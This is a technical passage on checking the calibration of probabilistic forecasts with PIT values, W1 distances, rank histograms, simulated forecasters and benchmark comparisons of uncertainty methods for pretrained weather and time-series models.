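1. For each forecast, draw an artificial outcome from the predictive distribution.
2. Calculate W1 for the artificial outcomes with exactly the same code, including any rounding, ranking or binning.
3. Repeat this several thousand times, and find the share of simulated values that are at least as large as the observed one. This share is the p-value.

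If the forecasts are independent and continuous, the analyst can skip the first step and draw n uniform numbers.

Consistency bands show the same noise on a plot. At each u, about 95% of perfect forecasters have a G(u) within 1.96√(u(1 − u)/n) of the diagonal. To contain the whole curve 95% of the time, the band must extend about 1.36/√n on each side of the diagonal, which is 0.136 for 100 forecasts. In a histogram with m bars, the share of outcomes in each bar has a standard error of √((1/m)(1 − 1/m)/n). In the scores tutorial, with 20 bars and 10,000 outcomes, this is 0.22 percentage points, so the observed range of 4.7% to 5.4% is what chance would produce.

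Subtracting the average noise from an observed W1 overcorrects when the forecasts are badly calibrated. Noise inflates W1 mainly because W1 takes the absolute value of each gap, so positive and negative gaps don't cancel. If the true gap at some point is large, noise is equally likely to make it a little larger or a little smaller, so the average hardly changes.

The triangle inequality gives a confidence interval for the true W1, because the observed and true W1 can't differ by more than the W1 distance between the observed PIT values and the distribution they come from. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, this distance tends to be greatest for mixtures of a uniform distribution and one with half its values at 0 and half at 1. At high confidence levels, the second component dominates. For that component, the distance is the error in the share of values at 0, which stays below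 0.98/√n about 95% of the time. An observed W1 of 0.15 from 100 independent forecasts therefore gives an approximate 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.25 for the true W1. The interval is wide because it makes no assumption about the shape of the PIT distribution.

Bootstrapping repeats the calculation on data drawn with replacement from the original record. If the forecasts come in groups, such as splits, stations or seasons, the analyst should draw whole groups to preserve any dependence within them, as Yadav and colleagues do with splits. But resampling adds noise to that already in the data. For a perfect forecaster, the resampled W1 averages 0.443/√n, about 40% more than the original, so an interval between percentiles of the resampled values tends to be too high. One pooled W1 reported by Yadav and colleagues is 0.007, close to the bottom of its interval of 0.005 to 0.024.

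Other calibration measures have similar problems. Takano, Nishida and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models*, studied the calibration slope and intercept of logistic prediction models. A conventional two-stage bootstrap gave intervals that contained the true value much less often than stated, even in larger samples. A bootstrap interval can show how much W1 varies between groups, but simulation under the null is the better test of calibration.

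### Forecasts that overlap

So far the forecasts have been independent. Suppose instead that a quantity changes by an independent, normally distributed amount each day, and that every day for a year a forecaster issues the true distribution of its value ten days ahead. Forecasts issued on consecutive days have nine of their ten daily changes in common, so their errors have a correlation of 0.9. The correlation falls by 0.1 for each further day between forecasts, reaching 0 when they are ten days apart.

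Positive correlation makes averages noisier. If ρ₁, ρ₂, … are the correlations between PIT values one day apart, two days apart and so on, the variance of their mean is larger than for independent values by a factor of about

1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …).

Here the factor is 9.8, so 365 forecasts contain about as much information about bias as 37 independent ones. The average W1 of this perfect forecaster is about 0.04, compared with the 0.016 that the formula gives for 365 independent forecasts. The standard error of central coverage rises less, because coverage depends on the size of the errors, not their direction.

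Dependence in space has the same effect and can be much stronger. The global weather experiment of Yadav and colleagues has 17,376 test forecasts over two years, about one per hour, each for 72 hours ahead. On a 2,048-point grid, this makes 35.6 million PIT values, for which the formula gives a noise level of 0.00005. But only about 240 non-overlapping forecasts fit in two years, and neighbouring grid points have similar weather. If each of these forecasts covered 20 independent regions, a number chosen only for illustration, the noise level would be 0.0045. The reported standard deviations come from 20 repetitions with different training data, all tested on 2017 and 2018, so they measure the variation from retraining but not how much W1 would change with different weather in the test years.

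Standard tests of uniformity assume that the values are independent, and they reject good forecasts too often when the values are dependent. Bröcker (2018), in *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence*, solves this problem for rank histograms using the property behind Dawid's result on independent PIT values. If a forecast is right given everything known when it was issued, its rank is independent of the ranks already observed by then. With a lead time of L steps, ranks at least L steps apart are therefore independent, so only the correlations at lags 1 to L − 1 need to be estimated. When L = 1, all the ranks are independent and the ordinary chi-square test is valid.

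For a single type of fault, Bröcker's test works as follows:

1. Choose the shape that the fault would give the histogram, such as a slope for bias or a U for underdispersion.
2. Give each rank a score that follows this shape, scaled so that uniform ranks have scores with mean 0 and variance 1. Let z₁, …, zₙ be the scores of the observed ranks.
3. Calculate d = (z₁ + … + zₙ)/√n.
4. Estimate the variance of d as v = 1 + 2(c₁ + … + c_{L−1}), where c_l is the average product of scores l steps apart.
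5. Compare d²/v with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom.

With several shapes, a covariance matrix replaces v. Choosing a few shapes also uses the order of the bars, which the ordinary chi-square test ignores.

Bröcker compared the ordinary and corrected tests on a simulated series in which each value was 0.95 times the previous one plus noise. The ensembles had seven members and were calibrated by construction. For 100 forecasts with a lead time of ten steps, the ordinary test gave a p-value of 0.0019, which would have led to wrongly rejecting calibration, while the corrected test gave 0.72. In 1,000 repetitions with 400 forecasts each, the corrected p-values were uniform, as they should be for calibrated forecasts, and the ordinary ones were too low. In a second experiment, with a simulated fluid flow, the correction made little difference. At the longest lead time, the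 p-value for a slope was 0.33 with the correction and 0.27 without it.

An analyst can use the same property to test W1 by keeping only every L-th forecast. For the ten-day forecasts, this leaves about 37 independent PIT values, with an average W1 of 0.052 under the null. This is only a little higher than the 0.04 for the full record, because most of the discarded forecasts added little information.

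However, ranks L steps apart are independent only if the forecaster makes full use of past outcomes. The town's climatological forecaster has uniform PIT values in the long run, but they will stay high for days during a warm spell. Marzban, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Effect of Correlations on Rank Histograms*, show that such persistence can be misleading. They simulated series of 1,000 steps with a correlation of 0.7 between neighbouring values, drawing forecasts and observations from the same distribution. One rank histogram sloped so clearly that anyone would have diagnosed bias. When they repeated the simulation 20 times and drew a boxplot for each rank, the slope turned out to be an extreme chance result.

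Real forecasts can't be rerun with different weather, so Marzban and colleagues obtained the boxplots by resampling blocks of the record. They used 1,387 two-day forecasts at each of 90 US weather stations, with blocks of one season, and reported that block size had little effect.

### Checking forecasts as outcomes arrive

Most tests also assume that the analyst chose the length of the record in advance. Someone who checks a forecast every week and stops when the p-value falls below 0.05 will eventually reject almost any forecaster. But a single test at the end of the year can miss a bias that changes direction in July, because the year's PIT values can still be close to uniform.

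Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, propose a test that remains valid under continuous checking. It uses e-values, which are non-negative numbers whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. To test whether PIT values are uniform, an analyst chooses any probability density f on [0, 1] before the outcome arrives, then evaluates it at the PIT value z. The result, f(z), is an e-value because its average under uniformity is the total area under f, which is 1. The analyst multiplies the e-values together over time and rejects calibration at the 5% level if the product ever reaches 20. For a perfect forecaster, the chance of this happening is at most 5%, however long the monitoring continues.

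An analyst who suspects that forecasts are too low might choose f(z) = 0.5 + z. A PIT value of 0.9 then multiplies the product by 1.4, and a PIT value of 0.2 multiplies it by 0.7. If the PIT values have density 2u, for which every central interval has perfect coverage, the product typically reaches 20 after about two dozen forecasts. If the forecasts were too high instead, the same f would make the product shrink. The choice of f therefore affects detection but not the protection against false alarms. In simulations, Arnold and colleagues found that their e-values had power competitive with that of established tests with a fixed sample size. The simple product applies to forecasts one step ahead. PIT values from longer lead times can depend on each other, and the method then needs an adjustment.

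### Forecasts given as samples

When a forecast consists of S samples, its PIT value depends only on the outcome's rank k, the number of samples below it (0 to S). If the outcome and the samples are independent draws from the same distribution, each of the S + 1 ranks has probability 1/(S + 1).

The obvious PIT value is k/S, the share of samples below the outcome. But these values are 0, 1/S, 2/S and so on up to 1, which can never be exactly uniform. Even if every rank is equally common, their W1 is

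(2S + 1)/(6S(S + 1)),

which is 0.017 for 19 samples and 0.003 for 99. No amount of data removes this error. Yadav and colleagues avoid it by calculating W1 from the rank histogram:

W1 = (1/(S + 1)) Σ |G_b − b/(S + 1)|,

where the sum runs over b = 1, …, S + 1 and G_b is the share of ranks below b. Take four samples, so that there are five ranks, and suppose that the ranks occur 3, 1, 2, 1 and 3 times in ten forecasts. The cumulative shares are 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 1, compared with 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 for uniform ranks. Two gaps of 0.1, divided by 5, give a W1 of 0.04.

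The range of 19 samples is a 90% interval because it contains 18 of the 20 equally likely gaps. With 99 samples, the interval from the 5th to the 95th sorted sample contains 90 of the 100 gaps, so its nominal level is also 90%.

The usual way of calculating quantiles gives a different answer. By default, R and Python's NumPy library interpolate between sorted samples, and for 19 samples they place the 5% quantile nine tenths of the way from the smallest to the second smallest. About 9.5% of outcomes fall below that point, so the "90% interval" covers only about 81% of outcomes even though the samples come from the true distribution. With 99 samples, it covers about 88%. Some of the undercoverage in a comparison of small ensembles may therefore come from the evaluation code.

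### Counts and ties

The proof that F(Y) is uniform assumed a continuous F, but counts are discrete. Suppose that a forecaster correctly gives a 50% chance of no storms next week, a 30% chance of one and a 20% chance of two. F(Y) can only be 0.5, 0.8 or 1, so its W1 is 0.19 although the forecast is perfect. The central "50% interval" runs from the 25% quantile, 0, to the 75% quantile, 1, so it contains 80% of outcomes. A fair check compares the interval's coverage with the 80% probability that the forecast gives it.

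The randomised PIT repairs the PIT values. Let F(y−) be the predicted probability of a result strictly below y, and let V be a uniform random number between 0 and 1. The randomised PIT value is

F(y−) + V(F(y) − F(y−)).

A week with one storm gets a value drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 0.8. If the forecast is right, such weeks occur 30% of the time, which matches the interval's length of 0.3. The same match holds for the other two outcomes, so the values are uniform overall.

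Because the points are random, two analysts with the same data can get different histograms. The R package scoringutils avoids this by default in *pit_histogram_sample*, which spreads the outcome's weight evenly from 0.5 to 0.8 instead of picking one random point in that range. With five bars, a third of the weight goes into the bar from 0.4 to 0.6 and two thirds into the next one. Averaging over the forecasts then gives a curve G with no added randomness, from which an analyst can calculate W1. The noise in this W1 is below 0.313/√n, so an analyst should simulate the null instead of using the formula. The function's documentation also describes the randomised version, but its printed formula mistakenly starts from F(y) instead of F(y−), which would give values above 1 for the weeks with two storms.

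Rainfall ensembles have ties because many members predict exactly zero. If 12 of 19 members are dry and so is the day, the outcome could have any of 13 ranks, and the fair solution is to choose one at random. Always choosing the lowest would create a tall bar on the left of the rank histogram and falsely suggest that the forecasts were too wet. But random ranks also make real errors look smaller. In a dry region where the outcome and all the members are zero on 80% of days, those days contribute uniform ranks. If W1 is 0.10 on the remaining days, it is 0.02 overall.

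When a forecast is published as a few quantiles, its PIT value is known only to within a range. Arnold and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest possible PIT values for each outcome and call the forecasts calibrated if the uniform distribution lies between the distributions of these two values.

### Choosing the bins

The number of bars in a rank histogram should divide S + 1. An ensemble with 51 members has 52 ranks, which split evenly into 4, 13, 26 or 52 bars. With ten bars, some would contain six ranks and others five, so even a perfect ensemble would have some bars 20% taller than others.

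Splitting the same forecasts into more bars also increases the noise relative to each bar's height. A bar that should contain 100 outcomes has a standard error of about 10, or 10% of its height, while a bar that should contain five has a standard error of about 2.2, or 45%. With 100 forecasts, five bars are therefore easier to read than 20, although five bars can't reveal a problem confined to the outermost 5%.

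Summaries of the bars have the same dependence. For n independent forecasts and m bars, a perfect forecaster's reliability index averages about √(2(m − 1)/(πn)). With 100 forecasts, this is 0.16 for five bars and 0.35 for 20. The ten-value example had an index of 0.4 with five bars, below the 0.48 that a perfect forecaster would average with ten forecasts. W1 is easier to compare between studies because it can be calculated directly from the PIT values, without bins.

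### Errors in the observations

An ensemble can also look miscalibrated because of errors in the observations. Hamill (2001), in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, warns that users who ignore these errors can misread the shape of a rank histogram.

Suppose an ensemble correctly gives the true temperature a standard deviation of 1 °C, and the thermometer has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. The recorded temperatures vary around the forecast centre with a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12 °C, so the ensemble looks about 11% too narrow.

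| Thermometer error (standard deviation) | Coverage of the 90% interval | W1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 90.0% | 0 |
| 0.5 °C | 85.9% | 0.018 |
| 1 °C | 75.5% | 0.054 |

The histogram would have a U shape, the usual sign of overconfidence. The problem is greatest for short-range forecasts, whose spread may be no larger than the measurement error.

The remedy is to add a random error, drawn from the distribution of the thermometer's errors, to each ensemble member before ranking the observation. The members and the observation then both include measurement error, and a good ensemble has uniform ranks again. This requires an estimate of the measurement error, and a wrong estimate can hide a fault in the ensemble. If the analyst assumes an error of 1 °C when it is really 0.5 °C, an ensemble that is too narrow may appear calibrated.

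Another solution is to widen the ensemble until it matches the recorded temperatures, which makes it a forecast of the thermometer's reading rather than the true temperature. An ensemble with a standard deviation of 1.12 °C is calibrated for the reading, but its 90% interval contains the true temperature 93.4% of the time.

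## Simulations in which the true distribution is known

The true distribution of real outcomes is unknown, so we can't check whether forecasts that pass a calibration test match it. In a simulation, the analyst chooses the true distribution and draws the outcomes from it. The analyst can therefore see when a summary fails to distinguish the ideal forecaster, who always issues the true distribution, from worse ones.

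### Four forecasters and 10,000 outcomes

Hamill used a simulation of this kind in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* to warn against trusting flat rank histograms. As Marzban and colleagues describe it, the rank histogram was almost flat even though the outcomes came from a standard normal distribution and the forecasts from a mixture of normal distributions with other means and standard deviations.

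Gneiting and colleagues built a larger experiment around Hamill's example. Nature draws a number μ from N(0, 1), then draws the outcome from N(μ, 1), and repeats this 10,000 times. In weather forecasting, μ would stand for everything that a forecaster could know about the current state of the atmosphere. Four forecasters compete:

- **Ideal.** This forecaster knows μ and issues N(μ, 1), the true distribution.
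- **Climatological.** This forecaster always issues N(0, 2), the overall distribution of outcomes.
- **Unfocused.** As in the town, this forecaster tosses a coin and issues an equal mixture of N(μ, 1) and a copy shifted up or down by 1.
- **Hamill's.** This is a master forecaster who hands each task at random to one of three students. All of them know μ, but one issues N(μ + 0.5, 1), another N(μ − 0.5, 1) and the third N(μ, 1.3²).

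All four PIT histograms looked flat. The table gives the other results. The log score is the average negative logarithm of the density that the forecaster gave to the outcome. Like the CRPS, it is a proper score, and lower is better.

| Forecaster | Coverage, 50% interval | Coverage, 90% interval | Width, 90% interval | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 | 1.41 |
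| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 | 1.75 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 | 1.53 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 | 1.52 |

Coverage does not rank the forecasters usefully here. At the 50% level, the ideal forecaster comes third, behind the unfocused forecaster and Hamill's. At the 90% level, Hamill's forecaster comes closer to 90% than the climatological forecaster, although the latter's true coverage is exactly 90%. With 10,000 outcomes, the standard errors are 0.5 percentage points at the 50% level and 0.3 at the 90% level, so most of these differences are noise.

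### Why Hamill's forecaster passes

The climatological and unfocused forecasters have exactly uniform PIT values, for reasons already given. Hamill's forecaster doesn't, but the departure is tiny. Let x be the p-quantile of the standard normal distribution. An outcome has a PIT value of at most p when it lies no more than x + 0.5 above μ for the first student, x − 0.5 for the second and 1.3x for the third. Each student has a third of the cases, so the share of PIT values that are at most p is

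G(p) = ⅓ [Φ(x + 0.5) + Φ(x − 0.5) + Φ(1.3x)].

At p = 0.95, the three terms are 0.984, 0.874 and 0.984, and their average is 0.947. The two biased students together produce a U-shaped histogram, and the third student's standard deviation of 1.3 produces a hump that almost exactly offsets it.

Gneiting and colleagues calculate that G(p) is never more than 0.0032 away from p. W1 is the average size of this gap, so it can't be larger than 0.0032, and integrating the formula gives about 0.0020. The students do far worse individually, with a W1 of 0.138 for each of the biased ones and 0.041 for the third.

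A W1 of 0.0020 is very hard to detect. A perfect forecaster averages a W1 of 0.0031 over 10,000 forecasts by chance. In the scores tutorial, which uses the same design, the ideal forecaster had a W1 of 0.0037, more than the largest value that Hamill's forecaster could have with unlimited data. A test based on W1 at the 5% level would need roughly 65,000 independent forecasts, or 178 years of daily forecasts, for an even chance of rejecting Hamill's forecaster.

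Coverage at an extreme level is a much more sensitive check in this case. The 99% interval of Hamill's forecaster misses 1.36% of outcomes instead of 1%, so 10,000 forecasts should produce about 136 misses, compared with 100 for a calibrated forecaster, with a standard error of 10. About 3,000 forecasts would give an even chance of detection. But an analyst would have to think of checking that level, and for the climatological and unfocused forecasters, checking coverage would not help at any level, however much data were pooled.

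### What width and the CRPS add

Unlike coverage, interval width distinguishes the four forecasters. The climatological forecaster's 90% intervals are 41% wider than the ideal forecaster's, the unfocused forecaster's are 12% wider and Hamill's are 10% wider. The CRPS and the log score rank the four in the same order.

The CRPS also needs far less data than W1. If an analyst scores the ideal forecaster and Hamill's on the same outcomes, their CRPS differs by 0.05 on average, and about a hundred forecasts give an even chance of a significant result. However, this comparison needs the ideal forecaster as a competitor. An analyst who had only Hamill's forecaster would see a CRPS of 0.61 and an average width of 3.62, and could not know that 0.56 and 3.29 were possible.

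Width and CRPS don't show what is wrong with a forecast, either. The climatological forecaster describes the uncertainty correctly for someone who doesn't know μ, and could improve only by learning more. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) likewise attributes the difference in sharpness between a climatological forecast and an ideal one only to the information they use. The unfocused forecaster and Hamill's forecaster, by contrast, already know μ but misuse it.

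The check for marginal calibration, which compares the average forecast with the overall distribution of outcomes, distinguishes these two kinds of fault. Outcomes have a variance of 2, as does the climatological forecaster's average forecast, but the average forecast has a variance of 2.5 for the unfocused forecaster and 2.4 for Hamill's forecaster. Gneiting and colleagues plotted the differences between the average forecasts and the distribution of outcomes, and found clear departures for these last two forecasters and only small fluctuations for the others.

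### Splitting the record into strata

An analyst can also detect the faults of all three imperfect forecasters by dividing the cases into groups of similar forecasts or situations (strata) and checking each group separately. Allen and colleagues give the general principle that a forecaster is calibrated with respect to some information if its PIT values are uniform and independent of that information. This is ordinary probabilistic calibration when there is no information, and auto-calibration when the information is the forecast itself.

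For Hamill's forecaster, the forecast is enough, because the third student's forecasts have a larger standard deviation than the others. For the unfocused forecaster, the analyst can select the forecasts with a mean above 0. The coin toss shifts the forecast mean, so a high mean is more often the result of an upward shift. About 69% of the selected forecasts are too high, and the rest are too low. The climatological forecaster always issues the same distribution, so the analyst has to split the cases by μ. These are the exact values that each split would give with unlimited data:

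| Forecaster | Stratum | W1 | Coverage of the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Any split by μ or by the forecast | 0 | 90% |
| Climatological | μ above 0 | 0.167 | 90% |
| Unfocused | Forecast mean above 0 | 0.050 | 90% |
| Hamill's | Standard deviation 1.3 | 0.041 | 96.8% |
| Hamill's | Standard deviation 1 | 0.019 | 85.8% |

About 600 forecasts, of which 200 would come from the third student, are now enough to detect a fault in Hamill's forecaster with W1.

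When μ is above 0, the outcome divided by √2 has the same distribution as the larger of two independent standard normal variables, so the climatological forecaster's PIT values have density 2u, as in the earlier example where the outcome was the higher of two temperatures. Central coverage is therefore right at every level in this half of the record, and by symmetry in the other half. The analyst has to split the record by the distance of μ from 0 to see the fault in coverage. The climatological forecaster's 90% interval covers 98% of outcomes when μ is 0 but only 63% when μ is 2 or −2.

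Outside a simulation, nobody observes μ, but a rival forecaster's predictions may contain information about it. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) develops this idea for real-valued outcomes, with diagnostic tools and tests for evaluating several forecasters together. Each forecaster must be calibrated given the others' forecasts as well as their own. The ideal forecaster meets this requirement regardless of the rivals' forecasts. The climatological forecaster fails if a competitor knows μ, because outcomes tend to be higher than the climatological forecast predicts when the competitor's forecast is high.

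### Splits that mislead

Strata can also make good forecasters look bad. The most common mistake is to choose them by outcome, for example by keeping only the hottest days. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather* (2022) repeats earlier advice against doing this for rank histograms. In the simulation, keeping only the cases with an outcome above 0 gives the ideal forecaster's PIT values a density of 2u and a W1 of 0.167. The climatological forecaster gets the same result when the analyst splits by μ, so selecting by outcome makes the best possible forecaster look miscalibrated. Excess PIT values allow a fair check of high outcomes.

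Forecasts issued as samples have a less obvious problem. *Rank histograms of stratified Monte-Carlo ensembles* (Siegert, Bröcker and Kantz, 2012) shows that a perfect ensemble can have uneven rank histograms within strata. Suppose ten ensemble members and the outcome are independent draws from the same distribution, and the analyst selects the days with a high ensemble mean. On those days the members are high partly by chance, and that chance variation doesn't affect the outcome. If the distribution is normal and the analyst selects the days when the ensemble mean is above its long-run average, the outcome exceeds a given member only 43% of the time, and the histogram slopes as if the forecasts were too high. One solution is to use some members to define the strata and rank the outcome only among the rest.

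Stratifying also leaves fewer forecasts in each group. If the record is split into ten groups of 1,000 forecasts, even a perfect forecaster has an average W1 of about 0.01 in each group, compared with 0.003 for the whole record. One of the ten groups may well look bad by chance. Bröcker recommends stratified rank histograms because they give a more detailed picture, but his correction for dependence between forecasts did not yet cover them.

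### How realistic the examples are

Gneiting and colleagues call their forecasters caricatures, though they add that climatological reference forecasts and conditional biases are common in practice. The simulation shows that forecasts with serious faults can still produce flat PIT histograms, but it can't show how often this happens.

The economists Mitchell and Wallis argue in *Evaluating density forecasts* that the example is unrealistic for time series and a weak basis for calling existing calibration checks inadequate. They construct a more realistic example in which established methods distinguish the competing forecasts, and conclude that a separate criterion of sharpness is unnecessary. Tsyplakov (2011), in a comment also titled *Evaluating density forecasts*, defends the use of scoring rules and proposes a more general way to test calibration.

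The simulations draw a new μ each time, independently of the last, so past outcomes contain no information about the next one, as they would in most real series. If μ had a correlation of 0.9 from one day to the next, the climatological forecaster's PIT values on consecutive days would have a correlation of about 0.43, and a test for independence would detect this with about 100 forecasts. Such a test helps only against forecasters who neglect the past. The unfocused forecaster and Hamill's would still have independent PIT values, because they know μ and their errors come from new random choices each day.

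Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?*, found a more natural way for errors to cancel, one that doesn't need a coin toss or three students. In one of their simulations, with 100,000 cases and 50 ensemble members, the outcomes have a variance of 1 over time. Each member has a variance of 4 and a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome, so the model exaggerates every swing away from the average. The members share a common centre, M, with a variance of 3.3, and scatter around it with a variance of 0.7. The covariance between M and the outcome Y is 1.8, so the variance of the error is

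Var(Y − M) = 1 + 3.3 − 2 × 1.8 = 0.7.

The error is exactly as large as the scatter and everything is normal, so the rank histogram is flat. But the outcome is on average only 0.55 times M, so the ensemble is too high when M is high and too low when M is low. When M is 4, the 90% interval runs from about 2.6 to 5.4, while the outcome is almost always close to 2.2, so the interval nearly always misses it. M is at least 4 away from 0 in about 3% of forecasts. Nearly all the outcomes outside the 90% intervals come from forecasts of extremes, when users are most likely to need the intervals.

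Splitting the forecasts by whether M is above or below 0 gives a W1 of about 0.25 in each half, compared with 0 overall. A simpler check is to compare the variance of the members over time with the variance of the outcomes. Here the two variances differ by a factor of four. Marzban and colleagues recommend plotting the difference between forecast and observed quantiles for the same purpose.

The same cancellation can occur with members that vary too little. Dirkson and Buehner simulated members with between a quarter and four times the true standard deviation. Rank histograms were flat along a whole line of combinations, only one of which was a reliable ensemble. They also examined five-day temperature forecasts from an operational weather ensemble over two summer months and concluded that such behaviour is plausible in practice. They warn that weather centres can make forecasts worse while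 improving the rank histogram if they tune an ensemble's spread to match the average error.

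## Benchmark comparisons on the same data

A benchmark, unlike a simulation, runs working methods on the same cases and scores them the same way, so it can show how often coverage, W1, interval width and the CRPS disagree in practice.

### Adding uncertainty to a trained model

Large pretrained models for weather and time series usually issue a single forecast. Yadav and colleagues compare methods that turn this forecast into a set of samples, and they report coverage, W1 and width together. Their own method, stochastic attention, randomly samples the attention weights of a finished model. In the forecasting tests, it has five rivals:

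- SWAG samples the network's weights from a normal distribution fitted to the values they took during training.
- MultiSWAG combines ten separately trained SWAG models.
- IVON learns a distribution over the weights during training.
- Contextual Dropout switches off parts of the network at random, at rates that depend on the input.
- Hierarchical Stochastic Attention (HSA) also randomises attention, but it does so while the network is training.

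Yadav and colleagues invented one of the six methods, so they had an interest in the result, and they also chose the other five and ran the tests. However, they publish several results unfavorable to their method.

The rivals' samples were far too close together, so Yadav and colleagues also report them after temperature scaling, a standard correction whose name has nothing to do with weather. It replaces each sample y in a forecast with

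ȳ + T(y − ȳ),

where ȳ is the mean of the samples and T is a single number, fitted on data outside the training and test sets. With T = 3, samples of 19, 20 and 21 become 17, 20 and 23. The centre stays the same, and every forecast widens by the same factor. The factor can be large. For SWAG's summer weather forecasts, the average interval width rose from 35 to about 1,020, which implies a T of about 29. Yadav and colleagues never rescale stochastic attention, so the comparison is between their method as it stands and corrected versions of its rivals.

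### Better coverage with a worse W1

The time-series benchmark uses TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, on measurements from electricity transformers. In the configuration that Yadav and colleagues describe most fully, the model takes 512 hours of a series as input and forecasts the next 96. There are seven series, 665 test windows and 100 samples per forecast.

Before scaling, the 95% intervals of the five competing methods covered between 4% and 34% of outcomes, compared with 87.8% for stochastic attention. Scaling raised the five methods' coverage to between 93% and 96%. All five were then closer to the nominal level than stochastic attention, but had a higher W1. The table gives interval widths in standard deviations of each series.

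| Method | Coverage of the 95% interval | W1 | Width of that interval | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic attention, unscaled | 87.8% | 0.029 | 1.75 | 0.429 |
| IVON, scaled | 93–96% | 0.041 | 2.49 | 0.401 |
| HSA, scaled | 93–96% | 0.050 | 2.52 | 0.464 |
| Contextual Dropout, scaled | 93–96% | 0.066 | 2.62 | 0.447 |
| MultiSWAG, scaled | 93–96% | 0.083 | 3.46 | 0.447 |
| SWAG, scaled | 93–96% | 0.088 | 4.51 | 0.452 |

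The rankings can reverse because coverage of the 95% interval depends on the PIT curve at only two points, 0.025 and 0.975. One well-chosen factor can usually correct the difference between the curve's values at those points without making the rest of the curve straight.

A small example gives numbers much like those in the table. Suppose that forecast errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 in half of the hours and 3 in the other half. One forecaster can tell the two kinds of hours apart but issues standard deviations that are 20% too small, 0.8 and 2.4. Another can't tell them apart and issues a standard deviation of 2.52 every hour, chosen so that the 95% interval covers 95% of outcomes.

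| Forecaster | 95% interval covers | 50% interval covers | W1 | Average width, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying spread, 20% too narrow | 88.3% | 41.1% | 0.035 | 6.3 |
| Constant spread | 95.0% | 67.0% | 0.051 | 9.9 |

The constant forecast is much too wide in quiet hours, so too many PIT values fall near 0.5. It is slightly too narrow in volatile hours, when 10% of outcomes fall outside the 95% interval. These errors cancel in the overall coverage of the 95% interval but not of the 50% interval. The difference shows up in W1 and also in the CRPS, which averages 1.14 for the first forecaster and 1.22 for the second.

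Scaled competing methods are less crude than the constant forecast because their spread varies with the input, but a single factor can't fix a spread that varies in the wrong places. Yadav and colleagues make the same argument for their method, saying that its spread already follows the input and needs only the right overall size.

Two details weaken the time-series comparison. The first is how the intervals were calculated. If the evaluation code used the usual interpolation between sorted samples, a "95%" interval from 100 calibrated samples would cover about 93% of outcomes. Stochastic attention's coverage would then be about five points too low instead of seven, and some rival methods' intervals would be slightly too wide.

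The test also contains little independent data. The windows start a day apart and each lasts four days, so most hours appear in four windows, and the test spans about 98 days of one transformer. If each series supplied one independent PIT value per non-overlapping window, a perfect forecaster would have an average W1 of about 0.024. The real noise level is probably lower, since four days contain more than one independent value, but the seven series also tend to move together. The difference between 0.029 and 0.041 could therefore be chance.

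The full set of results is stronger evidence, although its eight configurations use data from only two transformers. Stochastic attention had the lowest W1 in six configurations and the narrowest intervals in all eight. In the other two, W1 and width ranked different methods first. In one of these, scaled IVON had a W1 of 0.029 against 0.047 for stochastic attention, but scaled IVON's intervals were 1.8 times as wide.

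### Four measures and four winners

The weather benchmark uses ClimaX, a pretrained weather model, to forecast the 500 hPa geopotential three days ahead. This quantity measures the height at which the pressure falls to 500 hPa, and about 98 of its units correspond to 10 metres. Each forecast has 19 samples, so the range from the smallest to the largest is a 90% interval. In the table, accuracy is the correlation between forecast and observed departures from what is normal for that place.

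| Method | W1 before scaling | W1 after scaling | Width of the 90% interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSA | 0.186 | 0.041 | 2,453 | 0.784 |
| Stochastic attention | 0.047 | not scaled | 672 | 0.957 |
| MultiSWAG | 0.224 | 0.068 | 972 | 0.969 |
| SWAG | 0.225 | 0.068 | 1,040 | 0.969 |
| Contextual Dropout | 0.115 | 0.069 | 932 | 0.966 |
| IVON | 0.238 | 0.106 | 1,409 | 0.939 |

The intervals of stochastic attention covered 80% of outcomes, and those of the scaled competing methods covered 92% to 93%. The scaled competing methods have the best coverage, HSA has the lowest W1, stochastic attention has the narrowest intervals and MultiSWAG is the most accurate.

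HSA's W1 is 0.006 lower than that of stochastic attention, but its intervals are 3.7 times as wide, about 250 metres of height compared with 69. HSA replaced the attention mechanism that ClimaX had already learned to use with a new one and trained it, which cut accuracy from about 0.97 to 0.78. After scaling, its distributions were wide enough to match its larger errors. HSA therefore resembles the climatological forecaster, with good calibration and little information. Because it was not designed to be like this, it is better evidence than a constructed example that a low W1 can accompany a poor forecast.

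The difference of 0.006 itself is uncertain, because the noise from only two test years of weather could be almost as large.

W1 and coverage together also help show what is wrong with each method. If a normal forecast has the right centre but is too narrow, a W1 of 0.047 means that its standard deviation is 26% too small and its 90% interval covers 78% of outcomes. Stochastic attention covered 80%, so its main fault is probably a spread that is too small overall. If the normal forecast is instead too wide, a W1 of 0.068 means that its 90% interval covers 99% of outcomes. The scaled rivals with that W1 covered only 92% to 93%, so their distributions must be too wide in most cases and too narrow or off-centre in others, as in the example with quiet and volatile hours. This is consistent with the PIT histograms, where scaling turned the rivals' U shapes into humps.

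The width comparison favours stochastic attention more than it should, because its intervals also cover less. For normal errors, raising coverage from 80% to 92.5% requires intervals about 1.39 times as wide, which would increase stochastic attention's width from 672 to about 930, the same as Contextual Dropout's. The same calculation for the transformer data raises its width from 1.75 to about 2.2, which is still narrower than IVON's 2.49. These figures are rough, and scaling stochastic attention in the same way as its rivals would have made the widths directly comparable. Stochastic attention also needed only three minutes of computing to prepare for the weather model, whereas its rivals needed between 14 hours and 12 days.

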